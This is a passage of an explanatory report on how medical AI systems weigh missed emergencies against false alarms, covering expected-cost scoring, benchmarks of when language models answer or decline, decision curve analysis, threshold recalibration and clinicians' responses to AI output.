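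Even on this scale, the distance doesn't measure how many patients are affected. Two ratios lead to different advice only for people whose risk lies between the two thresholds. For a caller with risk p, the wrong choice does |(1 + r)p − 1| more expected harm than the right one, where r is the hospital's ratio and harm is measured in false alarms. Suppose the hospital wants a ratio of 10:1, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, and 1,000 people call.

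| | System at 100:1 | System at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 10:1 | 3.3 units | 1 unit |
| System's threshold | 1% | 16.7% |
| Callers between the two thresholds | 20, average risk 5% | 200, average risk 13% |
| Extra cost per caller | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Total extra cost | 9 | 86 |

The system with the much larger distance does about a tenth as much harm as the other, because few callers have a risk between 1% and 9.1%. The formula also shows that mistakes about callers whose risk is very close to the hospital's threshold do almost no harm, since the two choices are almost equally good for them.

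The distance also doesn't measure how good the system's risk estimates are. Like the radiologists compared earlier, two systems with the same ratio can miss very different numbers of emergencies.

### Expected cost

A hospital that knows the true outcomes can score a system by multiplying its misses by the number of false alarms the hospital considers as bad as one miss, then adding the false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people use a triage system and 100 of them have an emergency. System A catches 48% of the emergencies and raises false alarms for 10% of everyone else, which is roughly what Yamin and colleagues report for ChatGPT Health. System B catches 95% and raises false alarms for 20%, which is within the range they found for other models. System A produces 52 misses and 90 false alarms, and system B produces 5 misses and 180 false alarms.

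| Cost ratio | System A | System B | Send nobody | Send everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 142 | 185 | 100 | 900 |
| 5:1 | 350 | 205 | 500 | 900 |
| 10:1 | 610 | 230 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 200:1 | 10,490 | 1,180 | 20,000 | 900 |

System A does better than system B when a missed case counts the same as one false alarm, and worse when it counts as much as five. B misses 47 fewer cases than A but raises 90 more false alarms, so the two tie when a missed case counts as much as 90/47, or about 1.9, false alarms.

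A is the best option only for someone who considers a miss between 1.88 and 1.91 times as bad as a false alarm, so almost nobody should choose it. It raises 90 false alarms to catch 48 emergencies, so below 1.88:1 it is worse than sending nobody to hospital. The last two columns are needed to see this lower limit, because comparing A only with B would suggest that A suits anyone with a ratio below 1.9:1. At 1:1, for example, sending nobody would be better than using either system. B is best from 1.91:1 to 144:1, above which sending everybody would be better.

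As in the comparison of ChatGPT Health with other models, the result depends on how common emergencies are. If 10 of the 1,000 users had emergencies, A and B would tie at about 21:1, so a hospital has to use the share of emergencies among its own users.

Chance affects the result more as the ratio rises. If B's 5 misses came from a test with 100 independent emergencies, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Its weighted error total would then be between about 190 and 235 at 5:1, but between about 340 and 1,310 at 100:1. Someone who considers misses extremely serious therefore needs a test with many more emergencies.

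#### How much of the cost comes from the weighting

A system can have a high expected cost because its risk estimates are poor or because it uses a poor rule for acting on them. To separate the two, Yamin and colleagues take a model's own risk estimates and find the threshold that gives the lowest expected cost on cases that physicians have reviewed. Changing the threshold cannot reduce the cost below this minimum. Any cost above it comes from how the system turns risk into advice.

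Suppose system A's risk estimates follow a textbook ROC curve with an AUROC of 0.95. If one miss counts as much as five false alarms, the best threshold would produce 18 misses and 71 false alarms, for a weighted total of 161. System A's actual total is 350, so applying the best threshold to the same estimates would reduce it by 189.

It is harder to say how much of that 189 comes from a threshold in the wrong place and how much from applying it inconsistently, because a system below its ROC curve has no single corresponding point on the curve. A consistent system that caught 48% of emergencies would raise only about 8 false alarms and cost 268. On that comparison, the threshold accounts for 107 of the avoidable cost and inconsistency for 82. An equally valid comparison is with a consistent system that raises A's 90 false alarms. It would catch 85% of emergencies and cost 164, which leaves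 only 3 for the threshold and 186 for inconsistency.

In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by using the inferred error weights to pick the point on the curve. They simulate a perfectly consistent agent with the model's stated probabilities and inferred weights, and add up its errors using the target weights. They then simulate the agent again with the target weights instead of the inferred ones, and report the percentage reduction in this weighted total. If system A's inferred ratio put it at the point where it catches 48% of emergencies, the total would fall from 268 to 161, a 40% reduction.

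This percentage is a useful measure of misalignment because it estimates the gain from correcting the weighting alone. It had a correlation of 0.56 with the improvement that the models showed when instructed to use the target weights. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the team replaced the target weights with those implied by the models' decisions after the instruction. The higher figure isn't a forecast, since it relies on those later decisions, but it suggests that predictions erred mainly because models adopted the requested weights imperfectly. The researchers also chose the targets themselves, so the results show distance from a hypothetical preference, not from that of any patient or hospital.

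### Agreement with one clinician

An older approach does without cost ratios and counts how often a model makes the same choice as a particular person. Kohane proposed the Alignment Compliance Index in 2024 to measure how this agreement changes when someone tries to align the model. In the experiment with scarce appointments, each model chose between the patients in the 200 pairs three times. Kohane then showed it 100 other pairs with the preferred choices marked, and had it repeat the test. The index is

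ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

C is the model's average agreement with the clinician, and P is the average agreement between the model's own repeated runs. Both are kappa scores, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kohane set λ to 1, which gives the two changes equal weight.

| Model and instruction | Agreement with clinician | Agreement between runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
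| GPT-4o, shown examples | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced, shown examples | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown examples | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, told to maximise years of healthy life | 0.17 → 0.09 | −0.14 → 1.00 | 1.07 |

The last row has the highest score in the study, even though GPT-4o moved away from the clinician's choices. The instruction made GPT-4o's answers identical in every run, and the index counts that consistency as an improvement. A hospital that relied on the index could pick a model that consistently makes choices the hospital doesn't want.

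The index also measures a change, so it cannot show how large the gap is. On an easier set of 20 pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with Kohane perfectly before and after seeing examples, and its index was 0. A model that disagreed with him on every pair before and after would also score 0. Agreement after the instruction, C_after, would be a better measure of the remaining gap.

Even then, some of the disagreement may not be model error. Before the models were given any examples, their agreement with Kohane was 0.22 to 0.34 on pairs marked easy and 0.01 to 0.11 on pairs marked hard. Other doctors might also disagree with Kohane on the hard pairs, but the study had no second clinician to show how often. The task also cannot yield a cost ratio, because whichever patient the model chooses, one in each pair gets the appointment and the other waits.

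### Agreement with a panel of clinicians

Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, used a standard based on many clinicians' judgements. They studied how models assess blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, where treatment has to balance the danger of low glucose against that of high glucose. Their standard was the Glycemia Risk Index, a score on which higher numbers are worse. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, 330 clinicians ranked two-week glucose records from 225 adults on insulin, and researchers then fitted a formula that predicts those rankings. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* gives the formula:

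GRI = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

Each term is the percentage of time the patient spends in that range, and the score cannot exceed 100. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weight of 2.4 for mildly low glucose and 0.8 for mildly high glucose. The clinicians' rankings therefore imply that an hour of mildly low glucose is as bad as three hours of mildly high glucose. This 3:1 ratio gives the relative weight of two harms, as a cost ratio does for two errors.

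Chandak and colleagues gave five commercial models summaries of invented patients' glucose readings, two at a time, and asked which patient's glucose was better controlled. They turned each model's answers into a ranking and compared it with the index. Newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the index than older models' did. But when the researchers varied parts of the summaries, they found cases where the models weighed mild lows and mild highs differently from the index.

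A high correlation can hide such a disagreement because most patients differ so much from one another that any reasonable weights produce the same ranking. The three patients below are invented.

| | Mildly low | Mildly high | Very high | Index | Total time out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 4% | 10% | 0% | 17.6 | 14% |
| Patient 2 | 1% | 18% | 0% | 16.8 | 19% |
| Patient 3 | 4% | 25% | 30% | 77.6 | 59% |

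A model that added up the time out of range would rank patient 3 worst, as the index does. It would also rank patient 1 ahead of patient 2, whereas the index puts patient 2 slightly ahead. If most comparisons involve patients as different as 1 and 3, the model's rankings will match the index nearly all the time, even though it gives lows a third of the relative weight that clinicians do.

Triage tests have the same problem. Changing the cost ratio would almost never change the advice for a stroke or for a mild cold, so a test made up of such cases will show high agreement between a system and a hospital even if their ratios differ greatly. The informative cases are those with risks between the system's threshold and the hospital's.

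The index also has limits as a standard. It predicts how clinicians rank glucose records, but researchers have yet to establish how well it predicts long-term complications. It averages the clinicians' rankings and leaves out patients, some of whom may fear low glucose far more than the formula implies.

### Response to patients' stated values

Basu tested whether models change their recommendations when patients say what matters to them. The two cases were a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with an added statement by the patient, such as a wish to put quality of life before length of life. Four models answered each version once, giving 104 trials. They also rated how aggressive their own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to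 5.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

The last column covers only the eight statements for which Basu had predicted a direction. Statements about tolerance for risk, which come closest to a view on missed cases and false alarms, moved the ratings most, by an average of 1.2 points. Statements about autonomy moved them by 0.4.

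All four models reported taking the patient's values into account in every trial where the patient had stated any. These self-reports therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that responds strongly to those values from one that barely responds.

The shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, which is 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Basu's own sensitivity index gives the same percentages, but Basu understates the shifts by describing them as modest, at 3% to 7% of the maximum. The lower figures seem to come from dividing by four twice.

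It is unclear whether a shift of 13% to 27% is too small, because nobody specified how far each statement should move the recommendation. A patient who mildly prefers fewer side effects may still want the standard treatment. The starting point also limits the shift. Claude and Gemini began at 2, so even a patient who wanted the most conservative care could move their recommendations by only one point, or 25% of the maximum.

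The self-ratings are another weakness, because a model could change its rating without changing its advice, or the reverse, and no clinician checked for this. The differences between models are also uncertain, since the experiment used two cases and ran each version once. It shows that stated values can affect these models' answers, but measuring the gap between those answers and patients' preferences would require asking patients what recommendation they wanted.

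### A separate cost for every question

A simple agreement score counts all of a system's mistakes equally, and a single cost ratio covers only two kinds. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 test questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the questions have a known answer and come from existing tests in medicine, law, coding and other subjects. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the right response is to decline to answer.

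The penalties for wrong answers come from best-worst scaling. A judge looks at four questions and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model then uses the choices from many overlapping sets of four to put all the questions on one scale. Lei and colleagues set the middle of that scale at 2, so a wrong answer on a typical question loses twice as much as a right answer gains. The penalties range from 0.07 to 105.

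#### When a model should answer

A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the penalty for that question. Declining earns 1 point if the question is unanswerable but loses C_R points if it has an answer, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. The main analysis sets C_R at 2.

If a question has an answer and the model has a probability p of getting it right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Declining loses C_R. Answering is the better choice when

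p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

For a question where a wrong answer carries a penalty of 14.56, the model should answer only if it is at least 81% sure (12.56/15.56). If declining carried no penalty, the threshold would be 94%. At the median wrong-answer penalty of 2, the threshold is zero, so the model should answer however unsure it is. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the penalty for a needless refusal, which should reflect whether the user can easily get help from someone else.

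The figure of 14.56 comes from a question about a 51-year-old woman with a tremor in both hands that offers four drugs to choose from. GPT-5.6 Sol picked propranolol and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer. The benchmark counts declining as correct because the question gives no diagnosis. The formula behind the 81% threshold covers only questions that have an answer, so the threshold doesn't apply here. Under the same payoffs, if a model estimates a 10% chance that a question is unanswerable, it should answer only if its overall chance of being right is at least 83%. If the chance that it is unanswerable is above 16%, the model should decline even when one option would certainly be right if the question were answerable.

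#### Accuracy and utility

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and gave each a UtilityAUC score, which runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). To calculate it, they keep a growing share of a model's responses, starting with those it ranks highest, replace the rest with refusals, and average the points over all the shares. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
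|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 78.5% | 0.699 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of the 20 models but scored well below Gemini 3.6 Flash on utility. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably raise utility. When MiMo V2.5 reasoned first, its score on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82% to 58%, and its UtilityAUC fell to 0.691.

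Lei and colleagues conclude that better problem-solving does not reliably lead to better decisions about when to answer. The results support this, but they are weaker evidence that giving errors different penalties matters. The last six models in the table all answered 60% to 62% of answerable questions correctly, and they rank the same on utility as on declining unanswerable questions. That ranking could appear even if every wrong answer had the same penalty. Simply counting correct refusals as right answers would put Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 77% to 69%.

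The comparison between subjects is better evidence that the seriousness of mistakes matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped it in subjects where mistakes were minor, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's caution helped it where they were serious.

#### Whose costs they are

Seven language models set the costs, and six of them were also among the models tested. To check the costs, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students judge 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The students' ranking correlated with the models' ranking at 0.71. The two rankings also agreed among questions from the same source, so the agreement does not just reflect a shared view that medical errors are worse than trivia errors.

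However, a correlation between rankings confirms only the order of the penalties. The students could agree that a medication error is worse than a legal one but think it 50 times as bad, when the models' penalties make it only 5 times as bad. That difference would change the thresholds considerably. The students were also not patients or clinicians, and the researchers chose the median penalty and the penalty for a needless refusal. The ranking of the models changed little for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially from 16 upwards, where models that answer more readily moved up.

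A more basic limitation for triage is that the scale gives each question a single cost for any wrong answer. It can assign different costs to telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home and telling someone with heartburn to go to hospital, because these are different questions. But it can't show how a model trades one error against the other when a patient's condition is uncertain, which is what a cost ratio describes.

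### Comparisons with the people a system serves

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a clinical model's implied cost ratio with ratios elicited from the people it advises. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues see little reason to expect the defaults to match the preferences of clinicians, patients or health organisations, but they did not ask any of these groups.

Some studies come close to measuring this gap. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4 could predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The choices came from synthetic patients based on real patients' answers to a discrete choice experiment. However, a model could predict patients' choices well and still give advice that follows other priorities.

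Outside medicine, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, 2026) inferred how much language models would pay for features of a trip, using the same kind of choice model that Yamin and colleagues use for error weights. They compared the amounts with published values for people. The same design would work for triage, but it needs good human figures for the same decision, and those do not yet exist for chatbots.

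*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem by asking people and a model the same questions. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they preferred. Several features, such as income and longevity, affected the model's choices much as they affected people's. The model's choice also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

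A model could achieve that last result without distinguishing between individuals. If 70% of people prefer the same story, a model that always picks it will match 70% of them, while two people chosen at random will agree only 58% of the time. A triage chatbot that weighs missed cases against false alarms as the average patient does could likewise agree with patients more often than they agree with one another, and still suit many of them badly.

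## Correcting the gap by setting the threshold outside the model

A hospital that disagrees with how a system weighs missed cases against false alarms can change the threshold it applies to the system's probabilities without changing the system itself. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could find a suitable threshold from a modest sample of its own cases.

1. Collect local cases, including people who stayed at home, and have clinicians judge which of them needed emergency care.
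2. Ask the model for each person's probability of an emergency, without mentioning costs.
3. Choose a target ratio, such as 10:1.
4. Try every possible threshold. At each one, count the misses and the false alarms, multiply the misses by ten and add the two numbers.
5. Keep the threshold with the lowest total and apply it to new patients.
6. Repeat the exercise from time to time with fresh cases.

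The best-performing threshold corresponds to a cost ratio that Yamin and colleagues call the best fixed utility ratio. The target ratio expresses the hospital's preference, and the best fixed utility ratio is the setting at which a given model comes closest to meeting it. The two ratios would be the same if the model's probabilities were correct and there were plenty of cases. Most models in the triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the same target could require different thresholds for different models.

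The ADNEX model shows the difference in real patients. It estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as needless advanced surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the 10% threshold, it missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms, for a total of 344 when each missed cancer counts as nine false alarms. The lowest total, about 310, came at a threshold of 6%, which corresponds to a ratio of 16:1.

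The surgeons' target was still 9:1. The threshold had to be lower because ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. The paper's calibration figures imply that a predicted risk of 5% meant a real risk of about 11%, so a surgeon who wants to act at a real risk of 10% has to act at a predicted risk of about 5%.

No threshold can separate patients to whom the model gives the same probability. Yamin and colleagues found that weaker models gave probabilities in a narrow range. If a model gives nearly everyone either 5% or 20%, a hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm (a 9% threshold) will admit nearly all the same patients as one that considers it five times as bad (17%).

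### When people agree only on a range

The procedure needs one target ratio, and a hospital's staff may not agree on one. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, can still tell them whether a system is worth using. It relies on a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p\*/(1 − p\*)

TP is the number of sick patients the system flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and p\* the action threshold. The last factor equals 1/r, so at 9:1 it takes nine false alarms to cancel out one cancer found. For ADNEX at 10%, net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9), or 0.443. Using the model is therefore as good as finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless advanced surgery. Advanced surgery for everyone scores 0.428, and for nobody 0. The small difference between 0.443 and 0.428 is equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100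 women needless advanced surgery without missing any more cancers.

At a given threshold, net benefit ranks systems in the same order as expected cost, because every cancer a system doesn't find is a miss. But analysts normally calculate net benefit at the textbook threshold, so a poorly calibrated model gets a worse score. The sweep in step 4 compensates for poor calibration instead.

A decision curve plots net benefit at every reasonable threshold. Clinicians from several countries agreed only that the threshold for ADNEX should lie between 5% and 40%, which means counting a missed case as between 19 and 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Over that whole range, the model had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone or for nobody. Clinicians at either end of the range could therefore agree to use the model while still disagreeing about when to operate.

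Whether a test is worth using sometimes depends on how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe an invented test for aggressive prostate cancer with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in men of whom 10% have the disease. At a 10% threshold, the test has a net benefit of 0.030, compared with 0 for a biopsy for everyone. At 5%, the figures are 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for a biopsy for everyone. The two options are equal near 7%, so doctors in the same clinic with thresholds on either side of that figure would disagree about whether to use the test. In the same example, a prediction model based on several markers has the highest net benefit at every threshold above 2% or 3%, so the clinic could adopt it without its doctors agreeing on a threshold.

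Vickers and colleagues warn against using the net benefit curve to pick the threshold. Net benefit tends to be highest at low thresholds because false alarms count for little there, so choosing the peak would mean adopting the values of people who hardly mind false alarms. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) adds that comparing two models' net benefits at the same threshold has a clear meaning, but comparing one model's net benefits across thresholds does not. For models that inform several decisions, it proposes a single measure that covers many thresholds.

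In such a comparison, Vickers and colleagues would choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) compares ADNEX with a hypothetical standard test and finds a 26% chance that ADNEX is worse at one threshold where it looks better. A cautious hospital might then wait for more data. Waiting makes sense before buying a system, because the purchase is expensive to reverse, but it makes less sense when the hospital already owns the system and is only choosing between two settings.

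### Recalibration and cost-sensitive training

Recalibration corrects the probabilities and leaves the threshold at its textbook value. The usual method fits a logistic curve that adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose and specificity fell, as expected after correcting an underestimate. The AUROC stayed the same because the ranking of patients by predicted risk did not change.

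Recalibration is the better choice when a hospital uses more than one ratio, because a swept threshold serves only one. The predicted risk itself has to be accurate if patients can choose their own ratio or if a nurse tells them their risk. Recalibration also works better with small samples, since the curve is fitted to every case and the sweep depends mostly on the few near the threshold. But a simple curve can fit well overall and still fit badly at the threshold, so a hospital with a settled ratio and many reviewed cases may do better with the sweep.

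Common measures of calibration can hide such a problem. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, point out that low-risk patients dominate the standard average error when a disease is rare. Suppose a model correctly gives 980 of 1,000 callers a risk of 1%, but gives the other 20 a risk of 30% when their real risk is 60%. The average error is only 0.6 percentage points, although the model reports half the real risk for the callers most likely to need help.

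Cost-sensitive training builds the ratio into the model. The developer multiplies the training penalty for errors on sick patients by, say, ten. The model then learns to give odds about ten times the real ones, so a 50% cut-off on its score has the same effect as a 9% cut-off on the real risk. A caller with a real risk of 12% would get a score of 58%, which would badly mislead anyone who read it as a probability.

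For a flexible model, weighting produces much the same decisions as moving the threshold, but the developer has to retrain the model whenever the ratio changes. Weighting is more useful for software that outputs only yes or no, or for a model too simple to fit all patients well, because it changes which patients the model fits best. Developers also sometimes give sick patients extra weight just because they are rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that rarity does not show how harmful an error is. At a prevalence of 1%, balancing the sick and healthy groups treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as Youden's index would.

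### Mammograms that nobody reads

Radiologists are short of time, and more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a clinic might let software rule out the ones least likely to show it. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) worked out the effects of applying different cut-offs to scores from Mirai, an open-source model. They used 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer.

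| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms nobody would read | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Needless recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Extra missed cancers after the assumed improvement | none | 121 |

The last row assumes that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find 30% of the cancers they previously missed in those mammograms. Bernstein and colleagues present that figure as an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. If radiologists found 10% of those cancers, the 0.05 cut-off would miss about 17 extra cancers, and if they found none, it would miss 30. A clinic that adopted 0.05 as the safe setting would be relying on its radiologists to find more cancers when they have fewer mammograms to read.

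The 0.20 cut-off comes from Youden's index, and the paper describes it as mathematically optimal. At this prevalence, the index gives one missed cancer the same weight as 131 needless readings, although nobody chose that ratio. Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 would save about 360 readings and 28 needless recalls for each additional missed cancer. In the mammography study mentioned earlier, women accepted 500 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. By that standard, 0.20 is far too high unless radiologists could use the time saved to prevent substantial harm elsewhere.

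### Combining the software with a doctor

Hospitals can set their own threshold only where they have access to the model's scores. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) studied a commercial chest X-ray program in a Turkish emergency department. The manufacturer had fixed the cut-off at 50 out of 100, and scores of 50 or below were not accessible. Such a hospital can still change the balance between missed cases and false alarms by choosing how to combine the program's answer with a doctor's.

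Damar and Yaman compared the program with one emergency physician on 920 patients who also had a CT scan within four hours. Both checked each patient for eight findings, making 7,360 judgements each, and CT confirmed 1,232 findings. The error counts below are approximate.

| Rule for flagging a finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 62.0% | 92.5% | 468 | 460 |
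| Program alone | 73.0% | 97.0% | 333 | 184 |
| Either one flags it | 90.0% | 90.0% | 123 | 613 |
| Both flag it | 45.0% | 99.5% | 678 | 31 |

Compared with the program alone, the "either" rule avoids 210 misses and adds 429 false alarms, so it is better for anyone who considers a miss more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. The "both" rule is best only for someone who considers a false alarm more than twice as bad as a miss. That preference would be odd for a collapsed lung, but it might make sense for a finding that leads straight to a risky procedure.

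The hospital can use a different rule for each condition. The program alone found 59 of 65 collapsed lungs, with 2 false alarms. Adding the doctor would find 5 more but cause about 20 more false alarms. For nodules and masses, the program and the doctor together missed 22%, so a negative result from both cannot rule one out.

Breast screening programmes have tried a milder form of the "either" rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The conference could dismiss a false alarm before the woman heard about it, so each extra flag did much less harm.

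Another option is to pass only doubtful cases to a person. Strong and colleagues built a system that defers the cases with probabilities closest to 50% and lets each hospital decide how many to defer. This suits situations where a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. If a missed case is ten times as bad, the doubtful cases are those near 9%. The system would handle many of these by itself, while sending doctors patients at 50% who clearly need attention.

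### Too few cases, and patients who change

A threshold chosen from a handful of emergencies depends mostly on luck. If a sample contains 20 emergencies and the target is 10:1, one emergency with a stated risk of 3% is enough to lower the threshold from 9% to 3%, as long as fewer than ten healthy callers have risks in between. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition for judging a model's performance. If 1% of callers have an emergency, that means reviewing 10,000 to 20,000 calls. The triage study chose its thresholds on 64 emergency cases built from two scenarios and scored them on the same cases. Its results therefore show the best a threshold could do on those cases, not what a hospital should expect.

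Good overall performance doesn't remove this problem. In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026), a model kept an AUROC of about 0.85 on later patients and had a positive net benefit at a 5% threshold, but the uncertainty was too great to certify decisions about whom to refer.

A well-chosen threshold goes out of date when the share of callers with an emergency changes. Suppose a model's probabilities are correct when 10% of callers have an emergency, and then the share falls to 5% while the symptoms of sick and healthy callers stay the same. A stated risk of 9.1% now means a real risk of 4.5%, so the hospital's 10:1 policy has become 21:1. The hospital would have to raise the threshold to 17% to restore the 10:1 ratio.

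A test of Google's mammography system in London shows how soon a threshold can need changing. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the threshold on mammograms from around 2016 and ran the system silently alongside normal care from late 2023. After two weeks, it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so it still ranked them well, but the threshold no longer suited the new ones. Newer equipment was one likely cause, because in the older data the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

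The team wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After they reset the threshold, one service met that limit (6.7% against 4.7%) and the other did not (10.0% against 4.7%). They had to set the threshold by the recall rate because missed cancers can take years to appear. But the recall rate does not measure missed cancers, so a clinic could meet its target every month while the system missed more of them.

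Software updates can move the operating point too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. A clinic that uses the top score as its cut-off should recheck that cut-off after an update.

### How clinicians respond

When a doctor makes the final decision, the errors that reach patients depend on both the doctor and the software. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with results from a fake AI program. The analysis covered five radiologists, and the program was deliberately wrong about 12 patients. When it called a cancer normal, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up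 scan in 21% to 33% of readings, compared with 2.7% when unaided. When it called a healthy patient abnormal, they recommended a needless scan in 81% to 86% of readings, compared with 51% when unaided.

The experiment was small, with only four missed cancers and eight false alarms, and the unaided session always came first. But the increases are large, and how the AI result was presented seemed to matter. Radiologists who believed that the result would stay on file followed the AI's false alarms more often than those who believed the hospital would delete it (86.0% against 80.5%). This fits the brain-bleed survey, in which radiologists reported a fear of overriding software. Drawing a box around the suspicious area reduced misses from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the X-rays where the misses occurred had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, so radiologists could pay more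 attention to the other X-rays.

Such reactions would weaken the "either" rule, which reached 90% sensitivity with a doctor who never saw the program's answers. Of every 100 findings, the program missed 27 and the doctor caught 17 of those. If seeing "normal" on the screen made the doctor overlook 31% of the 17, as it did with the radiologists in the worst condition, sensitivity would fall to about 85%. Doctors who ignore alerts also lose the benefit of the software's correct warnings, as in the capsule video example. A hospital should therefore choose its threshold by counting the final decisions clinicians make while using the software. This takes longer than testing thresholds on stored probabilities, because clinicians have to work with each candidate threshold for a period.

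### Finding more cancers without more false alarms

In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening reduced missed cancers without adding false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. On these figures, people should prefer AI-supported screening however they weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Changing the threshold could not have achieved this improvement, which required better information or better use of the radiologists' time.

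The benefit may be smaller than the increase in sensitivity suggests. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with 44% less reading, and 5.0 per 1,000 in the other group. But cancers found between screenings were only slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The position paper leans towards a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

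The Swedish clinics used the whole improvement to find more cancers. A screening programme more worried about false alarms could instead have asked its radiologists to recall fewer women while keeping sensitivity at its old level.

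## Correcting the gap by instructing or training the model

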